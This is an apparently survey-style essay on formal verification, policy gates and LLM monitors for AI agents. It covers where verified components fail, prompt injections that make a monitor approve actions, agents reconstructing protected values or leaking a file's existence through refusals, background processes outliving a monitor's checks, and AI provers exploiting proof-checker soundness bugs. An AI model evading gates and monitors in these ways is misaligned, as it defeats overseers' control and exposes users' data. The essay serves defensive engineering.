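In *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, Hong, She and colleagues (2026) estimated how many of an agent's rules a program can enforce in this way. They first reviewed 80 benchmarks of agent safety and security. Of these, 49 gave the agent no safety policy, 19 gave only general goals, such as refusing anything "unsafe", and only 7 stated checkable requirements. Without written rules, the benchmarks were sometimes inconsistent. One required an agent to refuse, on privacy grounds, to say whether a sales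 lead was qualified, but to answer a nearly identical question in another task.

The researchers then examined the rules for three kinds of agent: customer-service agents, an in-car voice assistant and an assistant for medical records. The medical benchmark had no safety policy, so they used language models to write one with 88 rules. (Mondl and colleagues later translated this policy into Cedar.) They sorted the rules by hand and set aside any that placed no requirement on the agent's behaviour. A rule counted as enforceable if ordinary program code could enforce it with one or more of six methods:

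- checking a call's arguments against stored data
- requiring a fixed format for the model's output
- restricting the order of calls
- controlling where information flows
- asking the user for confirmation through fixed code, not through the model
- sending a prewritten reply

All the researchers discussed the borderline cases until they agreed.

| Agent | Enforceable rules | Share |
|---|---|---|
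| Customer service | 42 of 51 | 82% |
| In-car assistant | 17 of 18 | 94% |
| Medical records | 34 of 57 | 60% |
| Total | 93 of 126 | 74% |

Only 5 of these 93 rules, all for the medical assistant, require control over the order of calls or the flow of information. For agents with a few narrow tools, this is a reason to start with simple checks on single calls before building a system that tracks data. The same may not be true of agents with a shell, which the study didn't include.

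The rules that failed the test concerned tone, invented facts, conversational procedures or common sense. One forbids an airline's agent from offering compensation unless the customer explicitly asks for it. Hong and colleagues note that a programmer could make this rule enforceable by blocking the compensation tools until the customer's reply is exactly the word "compensation". This would also block compensation for a customer who writes "I want something for this delay".

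The 74% figure counts every rule equally, regardless of how much harm it prevents, so a rule about the format of a date counts as much as one about a lethal dose. The share is probably lower for a typical operator's wishes, because Hong and colleagues examined only policies that were already fairly precise, and their prompt for the first 50 medical rules asked for verifiable ones. However, they regard 74% as a lower bound, since other methods might enforce more rules. Some enforceable rules also need more work before they can be used. Hong and colleagues did not implement ten of the medical rules because these required expert knowledge, such as the right dosage units for each drug.

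In simulated conversations, agents without the checks broke enforceable rules in 20% to 78% of tasks, depending on the model and the setting. With the checks, they could not break these rules. With GPT-5, the task success rate also rose from 59% to 72% for the in-car assistant and from 59% to 67% for medical records. It barely changed for the airline, from 68% to 70%. Hong and colleagues suggest that the error messages helped because the agent could see which rule a call had broken and try again.

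### Sorting common harms

Some harms violate boundary properties, which a gate can check, and others violate content properties, which depend on meaning. Many involve both.

| Harm | Kind | What a formal rule can stop | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent refunds too much, or refunds an order twice | Boundary | Every such refund | Cases where the order record is wrong |
| The agent changes a protected system file | Boundary | Every change that the monitor can trace | Changes through untraced channels |
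| The agent uploads a secret file | Boundary | Uploads of files with the right label | Files that someone labelled Public by mistake |
| A customer gets a refund by lying | Mixed | Refunds above the price | The lie |
| An email reveals another customer's data | Mixed | Known values and forbidden recipients | Paraphrases and hints |
| The agent adds malicious code to a file it may edit | Mixed | Changes to other files | The purpose of the code |
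| Someone orders dangerous DNA | Mixed | Sequences on a list | New pathogens |
| The agent invents a fact or makes a false promise | Content | Errors in sentences that software fills in from a database | Errors in the rest of the text |
| The agent pressures a customer into dropping a fair claim | Content | Almost nothing | Almost everything |

A formal rule can sometimes limit a harm that it can't detect. No formula can establish whether a customer's jug really arrived broken, but a refund rule can ensure that a lying customer gets back no more than the price of the order. Such a limit works when the damage grows with the amount or the number of actions. The sceptics' argument is strongest where a limit fails because one permitted action can do all the damage, as with an order for a new pathogen or a well-placed backdoor in a program.

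A formal rule can catch only some leaks, because an agent can work out information it never received. In experiments by Millstone and colleagues, the gate kept protected values out of the agents' context, but four final answers contained an exact protected value that the agent had reconstructed. In another trial, an agent learned something from the number of rows the gate let through. If an agent may not see salaries but may count the employees who earn more than a given amount, it can find a salary by repeating the count with different amounts.

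Gates also have no effect on harm that requires no tool call. When Mondl and colleagues replayed 49 adversarial runs, their Cedar policy left seven unblocked. In five of these, the agent refused the request without using a tool, and in the other two it only looked up records. But the policy would also have left a run unblocked if the agent had given a doctor false information without using a tool.

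### Using an LLM monitor for the rest

Supporters of formal rules can reply that the rules don't have to catch everything. Hong and colleagues recommend enforcing as many requirements as possible with ordinary code and leaving the rest to language models, which cost more to run and make mistakes. An LLM monitor can check an email for false promises or a code change for a backdoor, but it may miss them.

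Tether's evaluation gives this division some support. The LLM monitor missed attacks inside scripts, and Tether blocked them. However, Tether can't check what a permitted edit means. If a deployment requires both monitors to approve an action, an action that Tether denies stays blocked even if a prompt injection makes the LLM monitor approve it.

However, using Tether together with the LLM monitor that has the written policy would also combine their false alarms. Sistla and colleagues did not test the two together, but the pair would wrongly block 6.4% of benign runs if their mistakes overlapped as much as possible on each benchmark, and 8.1% if they did not overlap at all. In the example of 100,000 runs, that is between about 6,300 and 8,100 false alarms.

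They also suggest a closer combination, in which a trusted language model classifies actions that Tether can't interpret, and Tether then applies its rules to the classifications. A proof about those rules would still be valid, but the protection would depend on the classifier being right.

Neither arrangement resolves Dickson's hardest cases. An LLM monitor might flag a request for a DNA sequence as suspicious, but like a formal verifier, it can't predict what a new virus would do in a human body, so its judgement of the request doesn't guarantee a safe outcome.

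## How verified components fail in practice

Even if a formal rule can express a harm, a proof usually covers only some of the parts that must work to prevent it. People disagree about whether such a proof protects the whole system. The best evidence comes from verified software that other people later tried to break.

### Where the bugs were

Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined three verified systems that keep copies of data on several servers in agreement. They found 16 bugs:

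| System | Interface code | Specification | Verification tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| IronFleet | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Verdi | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Chapar | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 11 | 2 | 3 |

The interface code connects the verified part to the network, the disk and the operating system. Nine of its 11 bugs made servers crash or hang. None of the 16 bugs was in the protocols the servers use to reach agreement, although Fonseca and colleagues searched for protocol bugs for more than eight months. These protocols are notoriously hard to program, and the developers had proved them correct. Users and developers of four unverified systems reported 12 protocol bugs in one year, but the comparison is rough because those systems had more features and far more users.

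Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011), in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, had already seen the same pattern in CompCert, a C compiler with a proof that it preserves a program's meaning. They compiled random programs with several compilers and compared the results. Six bugs that silently produced wrong code were in CompCert's front end, which had no proof at the time. Two others came from its formal description of the PowerPC processor, which left out a limit on the size of a number in one instruction. These two were not silent, because the assembler, the next program in the chain, rejected the faulty instructions. Every other compiler they tested had bugs in its middle stage, where most optimizations take place. In CompCert this stage was verified, and about six CPU-years of testing found no bugs there.

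Code written by AI fits the pattern too. Ten AI agents built lean-zip, a version of the zlib compression library in Lean, and proved that compressing and then decompressing any data under a gigabyte returns the original. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes how a Claude agent then attacked it for about 19 hours. In 105 million fuzzing runs, the agent found no memory errors in the verified code, but it found two faults elsewhere:

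- The part that reads zip archives had no proof. It reserved as much memory as a file's header asked for, so a tiny file could crash the program. The standard unzip program compares the header with the file's real size, so running both programs on the same files would have exposed the fault.
- Lean's runtime, the C++ code on which every compiled Lean program relies, had a buffer overflow. Shivakumar and colleagues list this runtime among the things that their verified gate, Agenra, has to trust.

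### Rules that are empty, weak or wrong

A faulty specification is harder to notice than a crash because the proof succeeds and the program may run normally. The clearest example for agents comes from Moon and Varshney, whose pipeline used language models to write the PocketFlow proofs.

The pipeline began with a template, which had fixed fields for recording what an agent has done and safety rules about those fields. Suppose one field, `reads`, lists every file the agent has read. The rule would be:

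```
for every path p in reads:  p begins with the workspace folder
```

The template suited the file-reading agent but had no fields for the effects of the agent that retrieves documents to answer questions. When the model that wrote the rules had no access to the program's code, it recorded those effects in the closest field, so the rule still restricted something. When the model had access to the code, it left that field unwritten, so the field's list was empty in every state the system could reach. A statement about every item in an empty list is always true, so Dafny proved the rule, which would have held whatever the agent retrieved.

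This specification passed all three of the pipeline's quality checks. One required only that the file parse and pass type checking. The other two required Dafny to reject the damaged proofs. The vacuity check removes the invariant to test whether the specification requires anything. If the proof still succeeds, the specification is too weak to be useful. The mutation check adds a plausible mistake to test whether the specification distinguishes a faulty proof from a sound one.

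Both damaged proofs failed, as they should, because other parts of the specification did require something. The checks tested the proof as a whole, not each safety rule, so they missed the one that required nothing. Moon and Varshney propose also checking that each rule applies to something in at least one reachable state. To pass, the rule above would need a possible run in which the agent reads a file and the list records it.

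Damaging the program instead of the proof would probably have exposed the empty rule too. Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines of IronFleet so that the server no longer discarded duplicate requests. The program still passed verification because the specification did not require the server to carry out each request only once. If the shop's refund system had such a specification, a later edit could make it pay a customer twice when the network delivered a request twice, and the proof would still succeed. IronFleet's developers knew about the omission but did not consider it a bug, because their definition of correctness did not include this requirement. They added a comment to the code explaining this.

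Vacuity checks, which detect trivially true specifications, would catch only a small share of bad specifications. *Re:Form* (2025) analysed 115 failed attempts by language models to write verified Dafny programs. The specification was trivially true in only 4 of them. In another 60 it was too weak or did not capture the intended behaviour, and in the remaining 51 the proof failed.

*Vero* (2026) used proofs to test the specifications themselves. AI agents tried to prove that a specification was false for the reference program, that no program could meet it, or that it contradicted another specification. This exposed 38 defects in 9 of 43 verified-software tasks. Claude Opus 4.8 found 33 of the defects and Codex found 30, so neither found them all. But this method can't detect a specification that is merely too weak, because the reference program satisfies it.

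A specification can also be precise and wrong. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) describes security software that AI agents wrote and proved in SPARK, a programming language designed for verification. One encryption routine packed two bits into each number, which was right for the smallest version of the algorithm but wrong for the larger ones. The specification contained the same mistake, so every proof succeeded. The developers found the error only when they tested the larger versions against known correct answers, which did not depend on anyone's reading of the standard in the way the specification did.

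### A correct gate with false inputs

A gate can apply a good rule correctly and still allow harm if the data it consults is wrong. In Agenra's example of the report for Alice, the gate relies on a designated directory for her address. An attacker who has taken over the directory can make it return the attacker's address, and the gate will let the report go there. Cancelling the address after a conflicting lookup doesn't help if the directory returns the same wrong address every time.

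Shivakumar and colleagues state this assumption and several others. The application has to interpret the user's request correctly and give each data source the right label. A "trusted" label means only that someone declared the source trusted. When an action needs approval, the gate checks that an unused approval exists, but it can't check whether the reviewer made a good decision.

The refund rule has the same weakness. If someone enters the $60 jug in the database at $600, the gate will allow a $600 refund. Further proofs about the gate would not prevent this, but the shop could compare the price with the amount that the payment service originally charged. An attacker would then have to change both records.

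Other failures come from trusting the wrong source, as in the earlier version of the refund tool, which took the price from the model. *After Cheap Discovery* (2026) warns that if a specification contains such a mistake, a proof will show only that the component meets the mistaken specification. The article adds that writing a specification partly addresses this problem, because developers have to state what they trust earlier than they otherwise would.

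### Effects that the proof leaves out

The refund proof assumes that the check, the payment and the marking happen as one indivisible step. Verdi's interface code relied on a similar assumption about the disk. After every 1,000 events it saved a snapshot of its data, but erased the old snapshot before the new one was safely stored, so a crash between the two steps lost the data. In the shop, a crash after the payment but before the marking would leave a refunded order unmarked, and the next request would trigger a second payment.

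Two overlapping calls can cause the same problem without a crash. The PocketFlow proof does not cover concurrency, and Agenra's proofs assume one call at a time. Fonseca and colleagues built a tool to find such faults. It duplicates and reorders network messages, interrupts disk writes and returns false errors from the operating system.

An agent with a shell can also start a background process that keeps running after the command finishes. A monitor that checks a command's effects may then finish checking before the process does anything harmful. Operators can forbid background processes, but some honest agents need them, for example to run a test server.

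A tool may also do more than it declares, like the batch tool whose undeclared deletion got past Agenra. Running each tool under a tracer and comparing its effects with its declaration would reveal some of these cases. Agenra's interface also does not protect against arbitrary Python code running in the same process, so a tool that runs such code there could bypass the gate.

The gate and the tool can also parse the same request differently. Verdi used spaces and line breaks to separate commands, but did not distinguish these separators from the same characters inside a client's data. A client could therefore send one request that the server read as several. The proof covered how the servers agreed on commands, but not how they parsed commands from a client's text. A gate that approves a line of text has the same problem if the shell then splits the line in a way the gate's check did not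 account for. Fonseca and colleagues suggest sending each message's length with it, so that its contents can't be mistaken for a separator. For an agent, passing the tool the same parsed arguments that the gate checked is safer still, because the text is parsed only once.

Two components that are each correct can still fail when combined. *Mechanized Foundations of Structural Governance* (2026) describes a permission system for agents in which one component used the name `compute.exec` for a permission that another listed only as `compute.code.execute`. Each component worked in isolation, so ordinary tests of either one would have passed. The developers found the mismatch on the 188th random request they used to compare the running system with its formal specification. This mismatch blocked a command that should have been allowed, but one in the other direction could have let a forbidden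 command through.

### What a refusal reveals

A gate can leak information even when it correctly blocks a call. *Causality Laundering* (Chinaei, 2026) describes an agent that follows a hidden instruction to read a protected file. The gate blocks the read, so the agent receives none of the contents. But if the error is "permission denied" rather than "file not found", it reveals that the file exists, and the agent can put that fact in an email.

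Tracking data does not catch this leak, because a refused call returns no data to label. A proof that nobody can read the file through the gate would still hold despite the leak. Chinaei describes three variants, in which the agent passes on what it learned from a single refusal, infers how the system works from many refusals, or first runs the result through a harmless tool, such as a calculator, to disguise where it came from.

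Chinaei's monitor records each refusal as an event and treats the next tool call as possibly influenced by it. This is deliberately overcautious, because nobody can see whether the refusal affected the model's decision. In a small test, the monitor blocked all three attacks, while a simpler data tracker missed them all. Only one of the three attacks relied on a refusal, and the test gives little evidence of how many harmless calls the monitor would block in normal use.

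The simplest fix is for the gate to refuse without giving a reason, but the tests by Sankar and colleagues and by Hong and colleagues suggest that agents do better when the gate explains its refusals. The shop could instead give full reasons for a customer's own order and the same short answer for every other order number, whether or not the order exists. The agent could then correct an honest mistake without learning about other customers.

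### Faults in the tools that check proofs

IronFleet's verification tools had a fault that made them accept any program, even one that asserted something false. The build program read the verifier's first message, which reported no errors, but ignored the next, which reported that the solver had crashed. The solver crashed because it was a 64-bit program packaged with 32-bit libraries. In a separate bug, the verifier reported success if the user interrupted it. Neither fault was in the core proof logic. A simple test that the tools reject a false statement would have caught the first fault.

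Faults in the core are rarer but do happen. In July 2026, developers fixed two bugs within a week in Lean's kernel, the part that checks proofs. Either bug could make the kernel accept a proof of any statement. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) reports that Patrick Hulin found the first with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. The second became known through a public "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem.

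The false disproof also passed Nanoda, a separately written checker. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) explains that Nanoda did not have the same bug, but Ramana Kumar, who discovered the kernel bug, had written a proof that also exploited an unrelated one in Nanoda. A second checker therefore protects well against accidental errors but less well against someone trying to exploit bugs in both.

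A third fault, which Trail of Bits used for its joke proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, was outside the kernel. Lean's compiled code for cutting up text gave a different answer from its logical definition, and the proof relied on the compiled code. Lean's command for listing a proof's assumptions would have shown this reliance, but it showed no assumptions for the false Collatz proof.

An AI system that tries millions of proofs and succeeds whenever the checker accepts one is more likely to exploit a kernel bug than an honest person, who is unlikely to do so by accident. Brossard (2026), in *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug*, quotes Lean's creator, Leo de Moura, as expecting more such cases because "AIs are really good at exploiting soundness bugs in the kernels." Developers can reduce the risk by rechecking old proofs after each kernel fix, which Brossard recommends for security-critical software.

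### Do partial proofs create false confidence?

Critics argue that a proof about one part can make people trust the rest too much. In *Verification Theatre*, Kobeissi (2026) makes this charge against two cryptographic libraries, libcrux and hpke-rs, after studying 13 vulnerabilities in them. Nine were in code without proofs, including a byte-order mistake that caused real decryption failures in part of Signal's encryption. The other four were in the specifications and proofs. One, an incorrect specification of multiplication, made some proofs unsound.

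Karthikeyan Bhargavan of Cryspen, the company behind libcrux, replied in February 2026 with *The strengths and limits of formal verification*. Bhargavan accepts that verified libraries have bugs but argues that proofs leave a much smaller area to search for them. The evidence is HACL*, an older library used in Firefox and Linux, which has about 135,000 lines of code generated from verified sources and 1,800 lines of unverified connecting code, slightly more than 1% of the total. In nine years, its developers twice found errors in the specifications. Users more often found bugs in the connecting code.

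Bhargavan also wrote that nobody had yet found a bug in libcrux's verified code. Kobeissi's paper, last revised in June, reports four faults in the verified area. The two claims may partly concern different things, since those four faults are in specifications and proofs, while Bhargavan was writing about code. But a user who sees the word "verified" would want to know about both kinds of fault.

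*Verification Facade* (Kobeissi, 2026) examines the tool that translates libcrux's Rust code into the language of its proofs, and identifies places where the translation changes the code's meaning. A translator belongs in the trusted base until someone verifies it, even if it follows fixed rules.

The evidence supports Bhargavan on where faults occur. In CompCert, lean-zip and the three distributed systems, testers found most of the faults in unproved code and none in the verified algorithms. Fonseca and colleagues explain that this is likely because a verified component can break a proved property only if the code has a bug and the specification or the verifier has a matching flaw that hides it.

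Kobeissi's criticism is stronger when it addresses how people describe verified software. A list of assumptions is useful only if it is complete, users can find it, and the developers actually run the proofs. Kobeissi found the same types of failure in AWS's verified cryptographic library, but the two projects differed greatly in how they documented the limits of their proofs and whether they reran the proofs automatically. A list can also become outdated. As *After Cheap Discovery* points out, a team under pressure to release can weaken a specification until the proof passes, so changes to specifications need the same review as changes to code.

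For an agent, even a clear list of assumptions may cover a lot of code. Agenra's assumptions fit on a page, but one of them is that every tool does only what it declares, which could cover far more code than the gate itself. Developers still have to test such assumptions. Fonseca and colleagues built a set of tests aimed only at the specifications, the verification tools and the interface code, and it detected 13 of the 16 bugs they had found. They designed the tests after finding the bugs, so the tests would probably do worse on a new system. The tests missed a crash when the program ran out of stack memory, the verifier reporting success after an interruption, and a check in a sample program that could never fail.

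## How to choose what to verify first

A team with a few months can't verify every component and test every assumption. *Agent Operating Systems (AOS)* (2026) gives a typical list of the software that an agent's safety depends on: the policy engine, the layer that checks permissions, the sandbox controls, the audit log and the code that manages stored state. These are all candidates for a proof, but the list doesn't rank them.

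### Six criteria

Severity matters most when nobody can undo the harm, because fixing the fault after it first occurs is then too late. The shop can often recover an excessive refund, but it can't recall an email containing a customer's address. AWS recommends that a person make the final decision on high-consequence actions. It also expects some fixed limits to remain however well an agent performs, because some actions have unacceptable consequences.

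A proof about a component is also more useful if the harm can only happen through that component. If the agent can reach the payment service by two routes, a proof about one doesn't protect the other. If three independent safeguards each prevent the same harm, a fault in any one of them matters less, so a proof about it is less useful.

Exposure to attackers matters because an attacker will search for bugs that might otherwise stay dormant for years. A hostile customer can influence the text that the output parser reads, so cases that are rare in ordinary use will occur more often.

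Next, the property has to be one that someone can state exactly. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026) suggests several properties to check with a model checker, including that no action runs without authorization, that an agent never delegates more permissions than it has, and that each side effect happens exactly once. All of these concern the control software, and nobody can write a comparably exact statement of "the email treats the customer fairly".

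Verification effort depends on a component's size, how often it changes, and the proof method. More code usually needs a longer specification, and each change can break a proof. A solver can recheck a short rule automatically after every edit, while someone may have to repair a longer proof.

Engineers can redesign a component to better meet these criteria, as AWS did with the Nitro Isolation Engine. Saidi explains in *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine* (2026) that the rest of the hypervisor can reach customers' data only through this small component's few functions. The redesign reduced the amount of code to verify. Within the component, AWS began with the calls that start, run and shut down a virtual machine. Chong, Dockins and colleagues report that the models and proofs total about 330,000 lines and that AWS will verify device management and interrupt handling later.

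### From a possible loss to a formal rule

The criteria help only if the team knows what could go wrong. Safety engineers in aviation and other fields use System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to find this out. They define the losses and hazards, model who controls what, identify unsafe control actions, and work out how those actions could happen (Thomas, 2020, *STPA Introduction*).

Leveson and Thomas's *STPA Handbook* (2018) defines a loss as anything unacceptable to the people with a stake in the system. A hazard is a system state that leads to a loss in the worst conditions, and an unsafe control action is one that leads to a hazard in a particular context. Because every finding traces back to a loss, a team can rank its findings by how bad those losses are.

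Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, adapt the method to agents. Their example is an agent that resolves calendar conflicts and can list events, update events and send emails. A user books an appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease at the same time as a meeting with Bob. The agent moves the meeting and sends Bob an email that gives the appointment as the reason in its subject line. No attacker is involved, and every tool works correctly.

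In STPA's terms, the analysis of this leak runs as follows:

1. *Value:* the user wants to keep medical information private.
2. *Loss:* a colleague learns about the treatment.
3. *Hazard:* an outgoing email contains private details of an event.
4. *Unsafe action:* the agent calls `send_email` with text based on an event that the recipient isn't attending.
5. *Requirement:* notification emails contain only essential event details, and no private reasons unless the user explicitly authorises them.
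6. *Specification:* event details are private to non-attendees, anything derived from them is at least as private, and no email may contain data that is private to its recipient.

The requirement is still plain English, which a model may or may not follow. The specification refers only to data, labels and recipients, so a gate can enforce it. One way to write it is to give each text t a set of permitted readers:

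```
readers(event)   = attendees(event)
readers(a and b) = readers(a) ∩ readers(b)
send_email(r, t) is allowed only if r ∈ readers(t)
```

Bob is attending the meeting but not the appointment. Only the user may read a text that draws on both events, so the gate blocks the email. The user can still confirm that Bob is allowed to know.

A second requirement, that attendees hear about changes promptly, becomes a rule about the order of calls: each `update_event` must be directly followed by one email to every attendee. A gate can block all other calls until the emails have gone out, but it can't make the agent send them. The two rules can also conflict. Doshi and colleagues mention a cautious policy that blocks all emails after the agent has listed the events. Under that policy, an agent that lists the events to find a clash could never send the required notices. Doshi and colleagues instead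 suggest hiding unrelated events from the model or using approved email templates.

To enforce the privacy rule, the gate has to know which data is private. Many agents connect to tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard that offers only a few optional hints about each tool and advises treating tools as untrusted. Doshi and colleagues propose three compulsory labels:

- *capabilities*, such as read-only, write-only or execute
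- *confidentiality*, meaning whether the information is sensitive
- *trust level*, meaning whether the tool's output is verified or untrusted

A label can also be "unsure", in which case the system asks the user. Users would then get questions only when a decision could cause a loss. A company can probably trust the labels on its own tools, but labels from an unknown supplier would need certification or some other check.

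Doshi and colleagues checked a small model of this design in Alloy, a tool that explores every run up to a fixed length. Alloy quickly found a leak in the model without the policies but found none once they were added. With the policies in place, the agent could still reschedule an event and notify the participants. The result applies only to the model, because the researchers had not yet built the engine that would intercept real tool calls.

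The handbook's four kinds of unsafe action are a useful checklist for refunds. The agent might fail to issue a refund that is due, issue one above the price, or issue a second before the tool has recorded the first. The fourth kind, an action that stops too soon or lasts too long, applies to continuous actions, such as a background process that a shell command starts. Different components address the three refund hazards. The policy can forbid a refund above the price, the refund tool has to prevent overlapping refunds, and only the loop or a member of staff can ensure that a valid refund goes out.

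There is still little evidence that STPA improves such choices. Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, applied it to a published safety argument for an AI system and found that it can identify causes that less structured methods may miss. Mylius also expects language models to do part of the work, which would make the analysis depend on those models. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to such an AI-assisted tool and finds hazards in the tool itself, such as a tampered system description that steers the analysis. STPA also assumes the worst case without estimating how likely it is, so a team must judge exposure separately.

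### How much assurance each part needs

A team that has chosen a component still has to choose how to check it. Brooker and Desai describe a wide range of methods used at AWS. AWS reserves proof for cases where the other methods are not enough, such as the critical security boundaries in authorization and virtualization. The table applies the six criteria to six methods. Property-based testing generates random inputs and checks a stated property on each one.

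| Method | When it is enough | Example at Amazon |
|---|---|---|
| Proof | One missed case is unacceptable, attackers will look for it, and the code is small | Isolation of virtual machines |
| Model checking | The danger lies in the order of events, and other checks compare the code with the design | The redesign that let the storage service S3 return the latest data on every read |
| Solver checks on rules | The rules are short, have no loops and change often | Cedar policies for agents |
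| Property-based testing | The team can state the property, and a missed case does limited damage | ShardStore, part of S3 |
| Fuzzing | Inputs vary too much to list, and a crash or a mismatch with a simpler version reveals the fault | A database feature that splits data across servers |
| Run-time checks | The team can't analyse the component but can stop or repair a violation in time | PObserve, which compares systems' logs with their formal design |

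Whether an error can be undone matters most for run-time checks. PObserve examines logs after the event, so a similar tool at the shop would report a double refund but, unlike a gate, would not stop it. Reporting may be enough for a $60 payment, but not for a leaked address, which can't be taken back.

AWS also injects faults, for example by making a service return errors. Amazon's retail site ran 733 such experiments before its 2024 Prime Day sale. Brooker and Desai cite a 2014 finding by Yuan and colleagues that mishandling of nonfatal errors caused 92% of the catastrophic failures in the distributed systems they tested. The refund tool needs a similar test, in which the payment service pays the customer but times out before confirming.

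One component can need several methods. Mulligan (2025) reports in *Nitro Isolation Engine* that AWS used property-based testing and a bounded model checker on the engine before adding the main proofs, and proved its locks correct with separate tools. AWS can also use one specification to guide model checking, supply the right answers for tests and set the standard for run-time checks, which spreads the work of writing it over several uses. Engineers' skills also affect the choice of method. Many AWS engineers found TLA+ hard to learn, so teams now often use P, a language that describes systems as communicating state machines.

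The name of a verification method can suggest more coverage than the method provides. *Agent Control Protocol* (Fernandez, 2026) describes a gate that scores the risk of each request, with a TLA+ model that a checker can run. The model omits the parts of the score that depend on context and history, which only tests cover. The central property, that identical requests get identical scores, holds automatically in the basic version because the score is a pure function of its inputs.

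*Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (Tuan and Sanyal, 2026) suggests starting with simulation and moving selected safety-critical properties to stricter methods. How far to go beyond simulation depends on regulation, the agent's autonomy and the consequences of failure. In the paper's trial of a bank's agent that screens customers against a sanctions list, simulation exposed two missed matches, caused by a rule that dropped the accents from Vietnamese names. A proof about the gate would not have caught the altered names.

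### A ranking for the refund agent

The scores below are illustrative guesses. Harm, path and exposure run from 1 (low) to 3 (high). Path measures how much the harm depends on this component alone, and exposure measures how easily an attacker could reach a fault in it. Statable is 1 if someone can write the property exactly, ½ if only in part, and 0 if not at all. Effort also runs from 1 to 3 and combines the component's size with the work caused by changes to it.

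```
priority = harm × path × exposure × statable ÷ effort
```

The formula multiplies its factors so that a zero on any one of them makes the whole score zero. Verifying a component doesn't help prevent a harm that the component can't cause, however severe the harm is, and a property can't be proved if nobody can state it.

| Component | Property | Harm | Path | Exposure | Statable | Effort | Priority |
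|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | No refund above the price, and one per order | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 27 |
| Gate | Allows only what the policy permits | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 13.5 |
| Output parser | Never crashes or changes a value | 1 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| Refund tool | One approved call causes one payment | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| Data tracking | No customer's data reaches another customer | 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 4.5 |
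| Sandbox | Nothing leaves except through the gate | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Agent loop | Handles every call and result correctly | 1 | 3 | 2 | ½ | 3 | 1 |
| Output filter | No email makes a false promise | 2 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The policy changes often, but its effort is low because a solver can recheck each version. The parser's harm is low because the gate still limits any amount the parser produces. Data tracking gets a 1 for path because a simple rule restricting lookups to the customer's own orders could prevent most leaks. The parser ranks above the refund tool only because it takes less work, and a shop that had already lost money to double refunds would be right to rank the refund tool higher.

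Now suppose the shop gives the agent a shell in the sandbox to process customers' attachments. The path scores for the policy and the gate fall to 2, because neither can determine what a command will do and a flaw in the sandbox would let the agent bypass both. The sandbox's path and exposure scores rise to 3 because the agent can now run attack code inside it. Data tracking also gets a 3 for path, but its effort score rises to 3 because it has to trace commands.

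| Component | Priority with three tools | Priority with a shell as well |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | 27 | 18 |
| Sandbox | 1.5 | 13.5 |
| Gate | 13.5 | 9 |
| Output parser | 9 | 9 |
| Data tracking | 4.5 | 9 |
| Refund tool | 6 | 6 |
| Agent loop | 1 | 1 |
| Output filter | 0 | 0 |

The policy stays first because checking it takes so little work. After that, the team's time is best spent on the sandbox, ahead of the gate. The shop could rent a sandbox whose isolation the provider has partly verified instead of writing the proof itself. The refund tool keeps its score only if the payment password stays outside the sandbox. According to NVIDIA, OpenShell keeps real credentials outside the agent's workload and inserts them only after its checks pass. The shop could also replace the shell with a narrow tool for reading attachments, which would restore the original order without any proof.

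### Why the four views rank the parts differently

Each of the main views amounts to changing one assumption in the first table.

| View | Assumption | New scores | Resulting order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gate first | The rules are short enough to get right by reading them | Policy exposure 1 | Gate 13.5, policy and parser 9, refund tool 6, data tracking 4.5, sandbox 1.5, loop 1 |
| Rules first | The shop can use a gate that others have already tested heavily | Gate exposure 1 | Policy 27, parser 9, refund tool 6, gate and data tracking 4.5, sandbox 1.5, loop 1 |
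| Data flow first | The serious harm comes from series of calls that each look harmless | Data tracking path 3, policy and gate path 1 | Data tracking 13.5, policy and parser 9, refund tool 6, gate 4.5, sandbox 1.5, loop 1 |
| Whole program | Proofs take almost no work | Effort 1 for everything | Policy and gate 27, refund tool 12, parser and data tracking 9, sandbox and loop 3 |

A team can test most of these assumptions on its own system. Reading the rules is less reliable when a language model writes them, as the defective candidate rules in *NOMOS* show. A well-tested gate helps only if the shop's own code passes it the right data. The data-flow assumption suits an agent that reads private files and sends messages, but Hong and colleagues found few rules that needed tracking across calls.

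The order matters less under the whole-program view, because a team that can produce proofs with almost no effort could verify everything it can specify. Even then, the loop is tied for last, because only half of its property can be stated exactly.

### Keeping track of what nobody has proved

Whatever order a team chooses, most of the system will remain unproved for some time. *STPA Handbook* shows the danger of leaving assumptions unchecked with the 2002 mid-air collision over Überlingen, Germany. The designers of the aircraft's collision-avoidance system assumed that pilots would follow its instructions over an air traffic controller's, and that airlines trained them to do so. The airline involved had not trained its pilots this way for a long time, and apparently nobody was responsible for checking. The rules also required two controllers on duty, but the control centre had been breaking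 that rule at night.

The *STPA Handbook* recommends recording four things: the assumption, how to check it, when to check it and what to do if it fails. For the refund agent, the list could begin like this:

| Assumption | Check | When | If it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| The recorded price is what the customer paid | Compare it with the original charge | Before each refund | Send the case to staff |
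| One approved call causes one payment | Match payments against refund marks | Every night | Pause refunds |
| The sandbox can reach only the gate | Try to contact other addresses from inside | After every configuration change | Stop the agent |
| The parser and the refund tool use the same units | Send known amounts through both | On every build | Block the release |

The action belongs in the list from the start because people tend to explain away a warning that would force an unwelcome decision. The handbook also suggests having someone outside the project do the checks. A similar separation is useful for tests because, as *The Prover Is the Judge* warns, an AI agent that writes both the code and its tests can build the same wrong assumption into both.

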